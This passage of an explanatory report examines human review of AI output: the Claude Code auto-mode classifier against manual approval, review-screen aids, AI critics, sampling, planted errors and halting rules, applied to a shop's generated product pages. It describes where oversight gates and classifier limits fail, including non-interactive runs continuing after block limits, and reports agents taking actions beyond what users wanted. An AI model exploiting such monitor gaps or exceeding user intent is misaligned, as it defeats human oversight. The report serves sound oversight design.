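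Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If testers could have overridden the classifier's blocks and had made the same decisions as in the study, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked. Testers might have done better if they had seen a warning from the classifier, since the study recorded their decisions on ordinary prompts.

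About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which looks like approval fatigue. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't just harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was random. If the people who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest, they might have done badly at the start too.

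Even with random timing, the rarity of dangerous commands could have contributed. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to think the next one is harmless too. To separate this effect from tiredness, researchers could give some testers a break after 50 prompts, or show some of them several dangerous commands along the way.

Neither explanation accounts for why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start of the session, when they had hardly had time to get tired. Perhaps many testers trusted the program, didn't understand the command, or saw no reason to care about a test environment.

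The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. A programmer whose company could lose its customer database would presumably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the true rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The use of that figure for the shop's reviewers in the lower break-even ratio is therefore a pessimistic assumption, not a measurement.

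Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but Anthropic built the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions and tested it on clearly dangerous commands. Programmers might do better compared with the classifier when judging whether a harmless-looking command suits the project.

The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. So the classifier probably didn't achieve its high catch rate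 by blocking nearly everything. But the false alarm rate comes from different users and an older version, so it and the 89% shouldn't be treated as results of the same test.

Anthropic's records of real sessions show the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

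### What approval rates can and can't reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it also says most of the commands are probably safe. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the commands were safe.

With $b$ as the share of commands that are bad, $s$ as the share of those that users reject, and $f$ as the share of good commands they reject, the rejection rate is

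$$bs + (1-b)f.$$

If 3% of commands are bad and users reject exactly those, they reject 3% of all commands. They also reject 3% if only 1% are bad, they catch 13.6% of those, and they reject 2.9% of the good commands because they would have done the job another way. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, although the first group catches every bad command and the second misses most of them. In Anthropic's earlier post, the approval rate was 93%. The increase could mean that users became less attentive, that the model proposed better commands, or that Anthropic counted different users.

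Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which is evidence that they don't simply approve whatever they see. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users know what they wanted, so they can judge it without knowing what an obscure command does. They may also reject a sound plan just to ask for a small change. The rejection rate suggests that people engage with a proposal when they understand it and care about the choice, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they accept.

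The shop should interpret its own logs with the same care. If reviewers rewrite a third of the descriptions and almost none of the warnings, they may be skipping the warnings, or the generator may be copying the warnings correctly from the manuals. Checking a sample of approved warnings against the manuals would show which explanation is right.

Counts of reviewers' comments are ambiguous in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Because the rate fell for both, trust in AI-written code can't fully explain the decline.

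Volume could account for much of the drop in comments per line. By the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the median increase per contributor may differ from the increase in the total code that reviewers had to read. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting the serious faults that people later found in the approved code.

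## Review screens that help people find errors

The reviewer who approved the radiator's description would probably have noticed the error if the screen had shown the manual's instruction beside the sentence that contradicted it. Screens can also offer a coloured mark, a score or an AI's opinion. In experiments, some of these aids made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when review matters most, which is when the AI is wrong.

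### Marking doubtful passages

Software can mark words as doubtful by colouring them, so that the reviewer looks at them more closely. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested such marks on professional translators who correct machine translations. Their work is close to the shop's task, because translators compare a text with its source and fix errors.

Twelve Italian and twelve Dutch translators edited machine translations of the same English medical abstracts and social media posts. Six worked without marks showing possible errors. Another six saw marks on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when editing the same text beforehand, which is about as good as such marks can get. For the other twelve, the marks came either from a model trained to detect translation errors or from the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers had also planted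 13 serious errors, for instance by deleting the "no" from "no significant differences".

| Source of the marks | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Other professionals' edits | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained error detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

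The last two columns give the average number of major errors that annotators found in a sample of each translator's edited text. The unedited translations had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

Translators with marks corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors. But they still left 40% of the planted errors in place when uncertainty marks covered every one. A mark shows the translator where to look, but the translator still has to work out what is wrong.

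The results for ordinary errors are less encouraging. Italian translators who saw automatic marks edited more than twice as much text as those without marks, yet left more major errors. Only three people worked with each version in each language, so one careless translator could account for much of the difference. The study doesn't establish that marks do harm, or that they reliably help with errors other than the planted ones.

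Many of the marks were, or appeared to be, false alarms. Translators changed only 20–37% of the marked text, and one described the marks as "more of an eye distraction". No kind of mark consistently made translators faster. Most said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for planted errors suggest that they had. A team that wants to know whether its marks work therefore has to count errors as well as ask its reviewers.

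### What marks do to unmarked errors

Marking suspected errors draws reviewers' attention to them and may draw it away from the rest of the text. Sarti and colleagues provide little evidence on this, because few of the planted errors went unmarked. All six translators working without marks removed an invented addition from one passage, but only three of six removed it when working with marks from the trained detector, which had left the addition unmarked. For an unmarked acronym elsewhere, corrections rose from one in six without marks to two in six with them. With so few translators, either difference could be due to chance.

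Whether marks help overall depends on how many errors they cover. Let $q$ be the share of errors with a mark and $r$ the reviewer's sensitivity without marks. With marks, the reviewer catches a share $r_1$ of the marked errors and $r_0$ of the unmarked ones. Marks increase the number of errors caught if

$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0 > r.$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors unaided and 90% of errors that the screen marks. If the screen marks 45% of errors, the sensitivity of Amazon's advertising gate, marking helps as long as the reviewer still catches at least about 35% of the unmarked ones. If it marks 90%, marking helps even if the reviewer misses every unmarked error.

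This calculation can mislead a shop that requires both a pass from the gate and a reviewer's approval. The gate already stops every field it marks, so the reviewer prevents bad releases only by finding errors the gate didn't mark. In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, reviewers catch 12 of the 20 bad fields that the gate passes. If marks elsewhere on the page halved that number to 6, the shop would release 14 bad fields instead of 8.

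Marks are therefore more useful for judging a known finding than for searching for unknown errors. The screen could first show each field without marks, then add them once the reviewer has read it.

### Evidence beside each claim

The alternative is to show reviewers what the software found without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and specially trained raters had established the right answers.

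The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects exact quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who had no training in fact-checking, were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below that of the people. The researchers then used these hard sentences to compare ten groups of about 70 raters, each with a different form of help or none. The table shows five of these groups.

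| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

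Search results with quotations were the only aid that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI can find the right quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced overreliance. Raters agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning had a similar harmful effect. When raters saw only a verdict, the drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was small enough to be chance, but that doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe. The opposing arguments caused no overreliance but didn't help either. They were very long, so raters may have ignored them.

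Warnings and extra pay didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeatedly told raters that the AI could be misleading, and offered some of them double pay for high accuracy. Those offered double pay still did worse when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the shop's screen is unlikely to do better.

Reading evidence takes time, and raters in a larger follow-up with quotations completed only about 15 sentences an hour. At that pace, reviewing the 670 fields that the shop's gate stops would take about 45 hours. Looking up a claim in one manual should be quicker than searching the web, but the shop would still benefit from reserving this kind of review for fields where an error matters.

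The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, more experienced raters judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help, and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Seeing the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. The shop's reviewers do this work every day, so they may resemble the later group. But the raters could search the web, whereas the shop's reviewers can't open the price list. Evidence that reviewers can't get any other way should remain useful however experienced they are.

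### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues also tested using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the majority verdict of several people otherwise.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts in 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people deciding the hard sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with quotations shown to the people | 91.3% | 167 |

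People had to judge only 15% of the sentences, but several people judged each one. With one typical reader per sentence, accuracy would have been about 88.7% without quotations and 89.6% with them. A team with one reviewer per field should therefore expect a smaller gain.

Practice may explain part of the improvement in the last row, because the round with quotations was open to people who had taken part before. When the researchers later compared experienced raters, the division reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. They also chose the 62% limit on the same sentences they used to report the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

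Later studies found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this division on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence couldn't be used to pick out the questions that it got wrong and people got right. Those questions were also rare, at only 8.9% of the total.

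The possible gain was larger in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). On its 3,957 questions, the AI alone was right 65.3% of the time, and always knowing whether to trust the AI or the people would have raised that to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and people. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the AI or the people alone, whichever did better.

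If the shop divided fields by the AI judge's confidence, the reviewer would see fields that the judge had only just passed, as well as flagged ones. This can work only if the judge is wrong more often when its confidence is low and reviewers do better than the judge on those fields. The shop should check a few hundred fields thoroughly to test both conditions before relying on this method.

### AI critics that point out faults

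A critic is a language model that lists specific objections to a text instead of giving one verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code. The researchers paid some programmers to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code and others to review it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

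CriticGPT also invented more faults. Critiques with more objections were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. Reviewers who started from a form already filled with CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and included fewer invented faults than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so the people mostly helped by removing false alarms.

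The critic was useful on finished work too. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic objected, a second person who saw the objection lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second readers without a critic did so for 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. The code was also short, and models have improved a lot since 2024, so the results are a better guide to how a critic can help than to how well a current one would perform.

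Newer experiments give designers reason to be cautious about other kinds of AI help. Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers with brief reasons, in random order and without confidence scores, to make it easier to reject the AI's top answer when it was wrong. On questions the AI got wrong, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

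Dividing the question into parts, with the AI filling in those it was confident about, had a similar result. On questions the AI got wrong, raters' accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. Raters were more accurate with both kinds of help when the AI was right. But when they judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the divided questions. Raters with help therefore missed more unsafe plans, though the comparison doesn't prove that the help was the cause.

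Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions into smaller ones helped people check facts and understand long texts, but did not help them recognise deception. The smaller questions may have covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. Similarly, a reviewer who judges each claim on a product page separately may approve them all even though the description contradicts the safety warning, so the review screen should show the two together.

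Several people who read the same critique may also stop judging independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper from the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but a team that asks for a second approver shouldn't show both people the same AI opinion before they decide.

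A reviewer who notices an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own rating in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right. On the shop's screen, a reviewer who disagrees with a claim should have to correct it or hold the field, not just leave a comment.

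### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

If people follow a verdict because they see it too early, the screen can delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such delays on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations.

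Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| What participants saw | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
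| Suggestion after a choice, wait or click | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's suggestion made people less likely to follow a wrong one, but people who never saw the suggestion still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The delay didn't improve accuracy over all questions, so it must have slightly reduced accuracy on the others. The three kinds of delay didn't differ measurably, so the shop could save time by hiding each finding behind a button instead of making a reviewer wait half a minute for every field.

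This works less well on a review screen. The software can hide a finding or a score until the reviewer has judged a field, but it can't hide the AI's main suggestion, because that is the text under review. Someone who reads "let it warm the room while you sleep" has already seen the AI's answer about how to use the radiator. For important facts, the reviewer could read the manual first and answer a short question such as "Can customers leave it on overnight?" before the description appears. None of these studies tested such a question, and asking one for every field would be too slow.

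### Proposals with less evidence

Some other features make sense because of the mistakes they would prevent, but there is little direct evidence that they help reviewers find errors. The shop should treat them as proposals to test.

Asking for a separate decision on each field makes it harder to approve a field unread, though a reviewer can still click five times without reading. The shop could ask for separate decisions only on fields that are new, changed or blocked.

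If a reviewer has already approved a page, the screen can show only what changed, with the old and new sentences side by side and the rest folded away. Like marking doubtful words, this draws attention away from the rest of the text, but it is less risky because somebody has already read that text. If the source data for unchanged text has changed, the screen must still unfold that text.

Citibank's final warning before the Revlon payment didn't state the amount. A useful message states the amount and the destination, such as "Publish this price, £43.99, on the UK site and two marketplaces." For a group of pages, the message should give the number of products and the largest price change. The button could read "Publish 1 description" instead of "OK", so that even someone who skips the message sees what clicking will do.

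**Review screens should not preselect "Approve."** If they do, a reviewer who presses Enter by habit publishes the page. The nearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, whose AI had filled in 96% of the parts on one set of questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. That study didn't test a preselected button, and CriticGPT's users did delete many prefilled comments. Still, leaving the choice blank adds one click and removes an obvious route to accidental approval.

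A free-text box for override reasons makes it easy to write "fine" or repeat the AI's explanation. The shop could instead ask reviewers to select, for every override, the line in the manual that settles the question. Someone who can't find one would have to leave the field blocked or ask a colleague. Reviewers might learn to click the first line they see, so somebody would have to check a sample of the reasons.

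To keep reviewers from overriding warnings they haven't read, as the Citigroup trader did, the screen should list findings from most to least harmful and block the override of any finding the reviewer hasn't opened.

Showing reviewers many items together might also help, because a wrong warning stands out beside 39 correct ones. *ExCritique* (2026) offers some support. It describes a visual tool for examining AI-written explanations alongside their automated scores. In a short, timed task, participants found more problem cases with this tool than with a baseline tool. The tool combines several features, so it isn't clear which helped.

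### The radiator page on two screens

Nobody has tested all these features together, so the new screen below is a reasoned design. Suppose the radiator's new description reads "It runs quietly. Set the timer and let it warm the room while you sleep." An AI judge has failed the word "quietly" because the data sheet gives no noise level. This is a false alarm, since the manual says the radiator has no fan and makes no noise. The second sentence contradicts the manual, but no check has caught it.

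The old screen shows all five fields at once, with "quietly" in red. A confidence score of 9/10 appears above them, along with the AI's reasoning that buyers want a heater that won't disturb their sleep. The "Approve page" button at the bottom is preselected.

The reviewer sees "quietly" marked in red, remembers that oil-filled radiators are quiet and presses Enter. The reviewer is right about the word, but the log records only "approved", so nobody repairs the check. Pressing Enter also publishes the dangerous sentence, which was not marked and seemed to fit the AI's reasoning about sleep.

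The new screen opens with the description, because that is the only field that has changed, and keeps the safety warning visible beside it. It shows no score, reasoning or marks. The review then takes six steps:

1. The screen shows Monday's sentence, "Switch it off before you go to bed", beside the new one about the timer.
2. Next to each claim it quotes the manual. Beside "runs quietly" is "The radiator has no fan and makes no noise", and beside the timer sentence is "Always switch the radiator off before going to bed".
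3. The reviewer chooses "supported", "contradicted" or "can't tell" for each claim, with nothing preselected. The reviewer marks the first as supported and the second as contradicted.
4. The field stays blocked until the reviewer corrects the contradicted sentence, which becomes "Use the timer to warm the room before bedtime, then switch the radiator off."
5. The software runs the checks on the corrected description and only now shows the finding on "quietly". The reviewer dismisses it as a false alarm and selects the manual's line about the fan as the reason. Because the correction came first, the dismissal applies to the final text.
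6. The button reads "Publish 1 description on the UK site". The reviewer clicks it, and the technical staff receive the dismissed finding so that they can let the check read the manual too.

This is slower than pressing Enter, so the shop might use it for descriptions and warnings but not for titles. It also depends heavily on the search that selects the quotations. If the search finds nothing about sleeping, the screen should show "No passage found", and the reviewer can choose "can't tell" to keep the field blocked. A passage that only looks relevant is more dangerous. If the screen shows "The timer can run for up to twelve hours" beside the sentence about sleeping, the reviewer may take it as support and approve the error. A link to that page of the full manual could help the reviewer find the instruction that the search missed.

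## Reviewing content that was generated unattended

Quoting the manual beside the radiator's description helps only if a reviewer opens the page. The shop's generator can write 2,000 pages overnight, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on each page can review about 120 in a six-hour day. The shop has to publish the rest unread or hold it for later review.

Some companies already let AI agents work through the night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes.

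If a generator started telling customers to leave their radiator on while they slept, somebody watching the run would probably stop it at the third page. An unattended generator puts that advice on every radiator page. It may also retry pages that fail a safety check until they pass. If a wrong data sheet makes every draft bad, and the check misses one bad draft in ten, a page has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts ($1 - 0.9^3$).

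Nuro picks overnight tasks with a measurable result, so the agent can check whether its work is improving. There is no similar measure of whether a product page is true. The shop can still let the generator write overnight but hold the pages until morning, which loses a few hours of sales but gives the shop time to read a sample before customers see anything. Similarly, one of Vorwerck's engineers reads the agent's code reviews before they go to colleagues, and another has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

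### How many items to read

If a share $p$ of the items is bad and a reviewer reads $n$ of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

items. With an error rate of 1%, that is 299. But including an error in the sample isn't the same as finding it. A reviewer with sensitivity $s$ finds errors at the rate $sp$, so $sp$ replaces $p$ in the formula. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the number rises to 498, and at the pessimistic 0.136 it is 2,202.

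Reviewers need much larger samples to find rare errors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Columbia University study of medical and life-science papers found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

| Share of items with an error | Items to read if the reviewer catches every error | Items to read if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
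| 1 in 100 | 299 | 498 |
| 1 in 277 | 829 | 1,382 |
| 1 in 2,828 | 8,471 | 14,119 |

The size of the batch hardly affects a random sample's chance of including an error, unless the sample is a large part of the batch. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, mentions an AI podcast company that has generated 200,000 episodes. If 1% of them had an error, a random sample of 299 would very probably include one, just as it would for a batch of 10,000. But the company would only learn that it had a problem, and about 2,000 faulty episodes would still be online.

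Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 299 items, the error rate is probably below 1%, but a batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 bad items. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the same result means the rate is probably below about 1.7%.

### One faulty template

These figures assume that errors occur independently. Suppose instead that the shop's 2,000 pages come from 40 templates, each a set of instructions for one type of product. The radiator template covers 20 pages and puts the same dangerous sentence on all of them. Every other page is fine, so the error rate is 1%.

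A random sample of 299 pages has a 96% chance of including a radiator page. But a reviewer who reads the first 299 pages of a queue sorted by product type has only about a 15% chance of seeing one, because the radiator pages are all grouped together.

Even with random selection, the figure of 498 no longer holds, because it depends on the reviewer having an independent 60% chance of catching each bad page. The sample would contain about five radiator pages with the same sentence, and a reviewer who believes that a timer makes a radiator safe overnight will approve all five. The chance of finding the fault therefore stays near 60%, however many copies the reviewer reads.

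Random sampling can also miss templates used for only a few pages. If the template for electric blankets covers only four pages, a random sample of 299 pages will include none of them slightly more than half the time.

The shop can fix most of this by reviewing one example of each field in each template. With 40 templates of five fields each, that means reading 200 fields instead of the 1,495 on 299 full pages. Those 200 readings cover every fault that a template repeats on all its pages. Giving a second example to a different reviewer raises the chance of catching such a fault from 60% to 84%, and a third reviewer raises it to 94%, if their mistakes are independent. The extra readings add nothing if the reviewers all share the same mistaken belief about timers.

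Repeated errors can also come from one manufacturer's incorrect data sheets or a bad translation into one language. Translation errors matter for a company like Adobe, which has pages in more than 30 languages. The shop should sample by manufacturer and language too, and keep a random sample of the whole batch to look for errors that occur only once. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its number of pages, or the four blanket pages will count as much as a template with 200.

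When a reviewer finds an error in one of these samples, the shop should correct that page and hold every page from the same template until somebody knows how many contain the error.

### What a queue of flagged items leaves out

If reviewers read only the fields that the gate has stopped, they can measure its false alarms but not its misses. Compare two nights on which the shop generates 10,000 fields and the gate wrongly stops 5% of the good ones:

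| | Accurate gate | Weak gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad fields in the batch | 100 | 200 |
| Share of bad fields the gate catches | 90% | 45% |
| Bad fields in the review queue | 90 | 90 |
| Good fields in the review queue | 495 | 490 |
| Bad fields published unread | 10 | 110 |

The two queues look almost identical, although the weak gate lets through eleven times as many errors. A random sample of 1,000 fields that the gate passed would contain about one bad field on the first night and 12 on the second. Reviewers who catch 60% of bad fields would find about seven of the 12, enough to show that something is wrong.

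Finding a bad field among those the gate passed takes more reading when the gate is good. In the usual hypothetical batch, only 20 of the 9,330 passed fields are bad, so a reviewer who catches every bad field they read would still need to read about 1,300 passed fields for a 95% chance of finding one. A reviewer who catches 60% would need to read about 2,200. The shop can reasonably concentrate on warnings and prices and accept knowing less about titles.

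### Planted errors

All these sample sizes depend on the reviewers' sensitivity, which the shop can measure by planting known errors in the queue. Airports do this with X-ray software that adds the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag and then notifies the screener it was a test. Companies that pay people to label data also mix in items with known answers.

Suppose the shop plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30. Their estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.72. If they also found 90 real errors in the same work, there were probably about $90/0.6 = 150$, so they missed about 60. Given the interval, they could have missed anywhere from about 35 to 105.

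The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) describes Draft One, the police supplier Axon's program for drafting reports from body-camera recordings. A department can have it insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel, to make sure officers read the draft. Axon's chief executive conceded that most departments didn't want the feature.

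An officer who deletes the squirrel has read that sentence but might still miss a wrong name. If the shop's reviewers caught 90% of such easy planted errors, the same calculation would estimate that they had missed 10 errors instead of 60. The shop should therefore plant errors like those it has found in its own pages, such as a deleted "not" or a believable wrong price.

Planting 50 errors among the 9,330 passed fields would also raise the share of fields with errors from 0.2% to about 0.75%. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the result would overstate how well reviewers normally catch them. Spreading the planted errors over ten weeks reduces this effect.

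A plant that reaches customers is worse than no test at all. Axon's program puts its silly sentences into the draft itself, so one that an officer missed could presumably end up in a police report. The vendor in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands avoided this problem by changing only the text on the tester's screen. The shop could use these safeguards:

1. The software adds the error to a copy that only the review screen can read. The publishing program takes its text from a separate store that has never held the planted version.
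2. A hard block on the plant's identifier stops it from going live, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. Just before publication, the software compares every outgoing field with the fingerprints of all current plants.
4. The screen reveals the plant straight after the decision and shows the real field, which nobody has reviewed yet.
5. The software keeps decisions about plants out of the ordinary approval and override records.

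The software that runs the test can fail too. The digital-rights group EFF reports that, on at least three occasions, a bug in Draft One let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread reports. The shop should therefore test the block by trying to publish a harmless planted item before it uses any dangerous ones.

### Rules that halt a run

A halting rule stops an unattended run when something looks wrong. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change these limits, according to Anthropic's current documentation, and approving the action they're asked about switches auto mode back on.

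The rule has the least effect in a non-interactive run, where the program can't ask a person. The blocked action doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working even after it reaches a limit. Anthropic's earlier engineering post said that the program would end such a run, and described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. Letting the run continue keeps a few false alarms from wasting a night's work, but it also gives an agent that keeps pushing more attempts. Anyone who relies on the limits overnight should test what their own version does.

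The limits of twenty stops in total and three in a row don't suit a page generator either. Anthropic's earlier classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4%, so it would produce twenty false alarms in about 5,000 actions. The shop's gate stops 6.7% of fields, so it would reach twenty stops after about 300 fields. It would also stop three fields in a row by chance about three times a night.

A better rule for the shop counts failures separately for each field of each template and halts the template if six or more of the first 20 fail. If 6.7% normally fail, this would happen by chance about once in 650 cases. With 200 combinations of template and field, that means about one false halt every three nights. If a fault makes half the fields in a combination fail, the rule halts the template 98% of the time. The other templates can continue, so a fault in the radiator pages doesn't stop the kettle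 pages.

The run should also stop when the gate passes too many fields in a row. If 6.7% of fields normally fail and the failures are scattered at random, the chance of 200 straight passes is about one in a million, so the gate has probably broken. Claude Code has a rule for a related fault: if the server that reviews the agent's actions returns no verdict, the program denies the action, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

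None of these rules would have stopped the radiator template, because the dangerous sentence passed every check. The shop could catch such a sentence by generating the first page from each new or changed template in the afternoon and having somebody read that page before the overnight run. The hard block on sharp price changes across a batch can also halt the run.

A halt has to stop publication as well as generation, or finished pages will go live while generation is paused. Restarting should require somebody to record what they fixed. In Claude Code, one approval is enough to resume, which is convenient for a programmer at the keyboard but makes restarting too easy for a manager called at 3 a.m.

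### What override records can show about a gate

Override records are most useful for finding where a gate goes wrong. If reviewers release 95% of the "safe to leave" findings in safety warnings but only 5% of those in descriptions, the phrase check probably needs a separate rule for warnings. A sudden rise in overrides after an update to a check suggests that the new version is faulty.

The override rate is a poor measure of false alarms, though. In the example with two checks, reviewers would release 89% of the fields stopped by the disease-name check, and 88% of those fields were fine. They would also release 54% of the fields stopped by the missing-warning check, but only 25% of those were fine. A manager who compared the override rates would conclude that the missing-warning check was wrong more than half the time.

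Counting blocks also doesn't show whether a classifier is blocking the right actions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code session transcripts included a block by the classifier. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks, but it could equally be blocking harmless actions in some of those sessions. Someone would have to check the blocked actions to find out.

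Retraining a gate on overrides that nobody has verified is riskier. Suppose the shop labels all 538 overridden fields in the hypothetical batch as good, including the 72 bad ones, and the retrained gate learns to agree with the reviewers exactly:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fields the gate stops | 670 | 132 |
| Bad fields the gate catches, out of 200 | 180 | 108 |
| Findings reviewers override | 538 | 0 |
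| Bad fields released under the flagged-items rule | 92 | 92 |

Retraining the gate hasn't changed the number of bad releases, because reviewers were already releasing the 72 errors. The retrained gate seems perfect because reviewers agree with every finding and have far less to read, but nobody sees those 72 errors now, so a better screen or a more careful reviewer can't catch them. If the shop then stops paying for review and relies on the gate alone, it will release 92 bad fields instead of the 20 that the old gate would have missed.

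Reviewers' errors do the most harm when they are consistent. If reviewers always approve unsafe sentences about leaving heaters on overnight, every such example is mislabelled, and a safety check trained on those labels learns to approve them too. Random errors do less harm because most examples of each kind still carry the right label, and a large training set partly averages out the mistakes.

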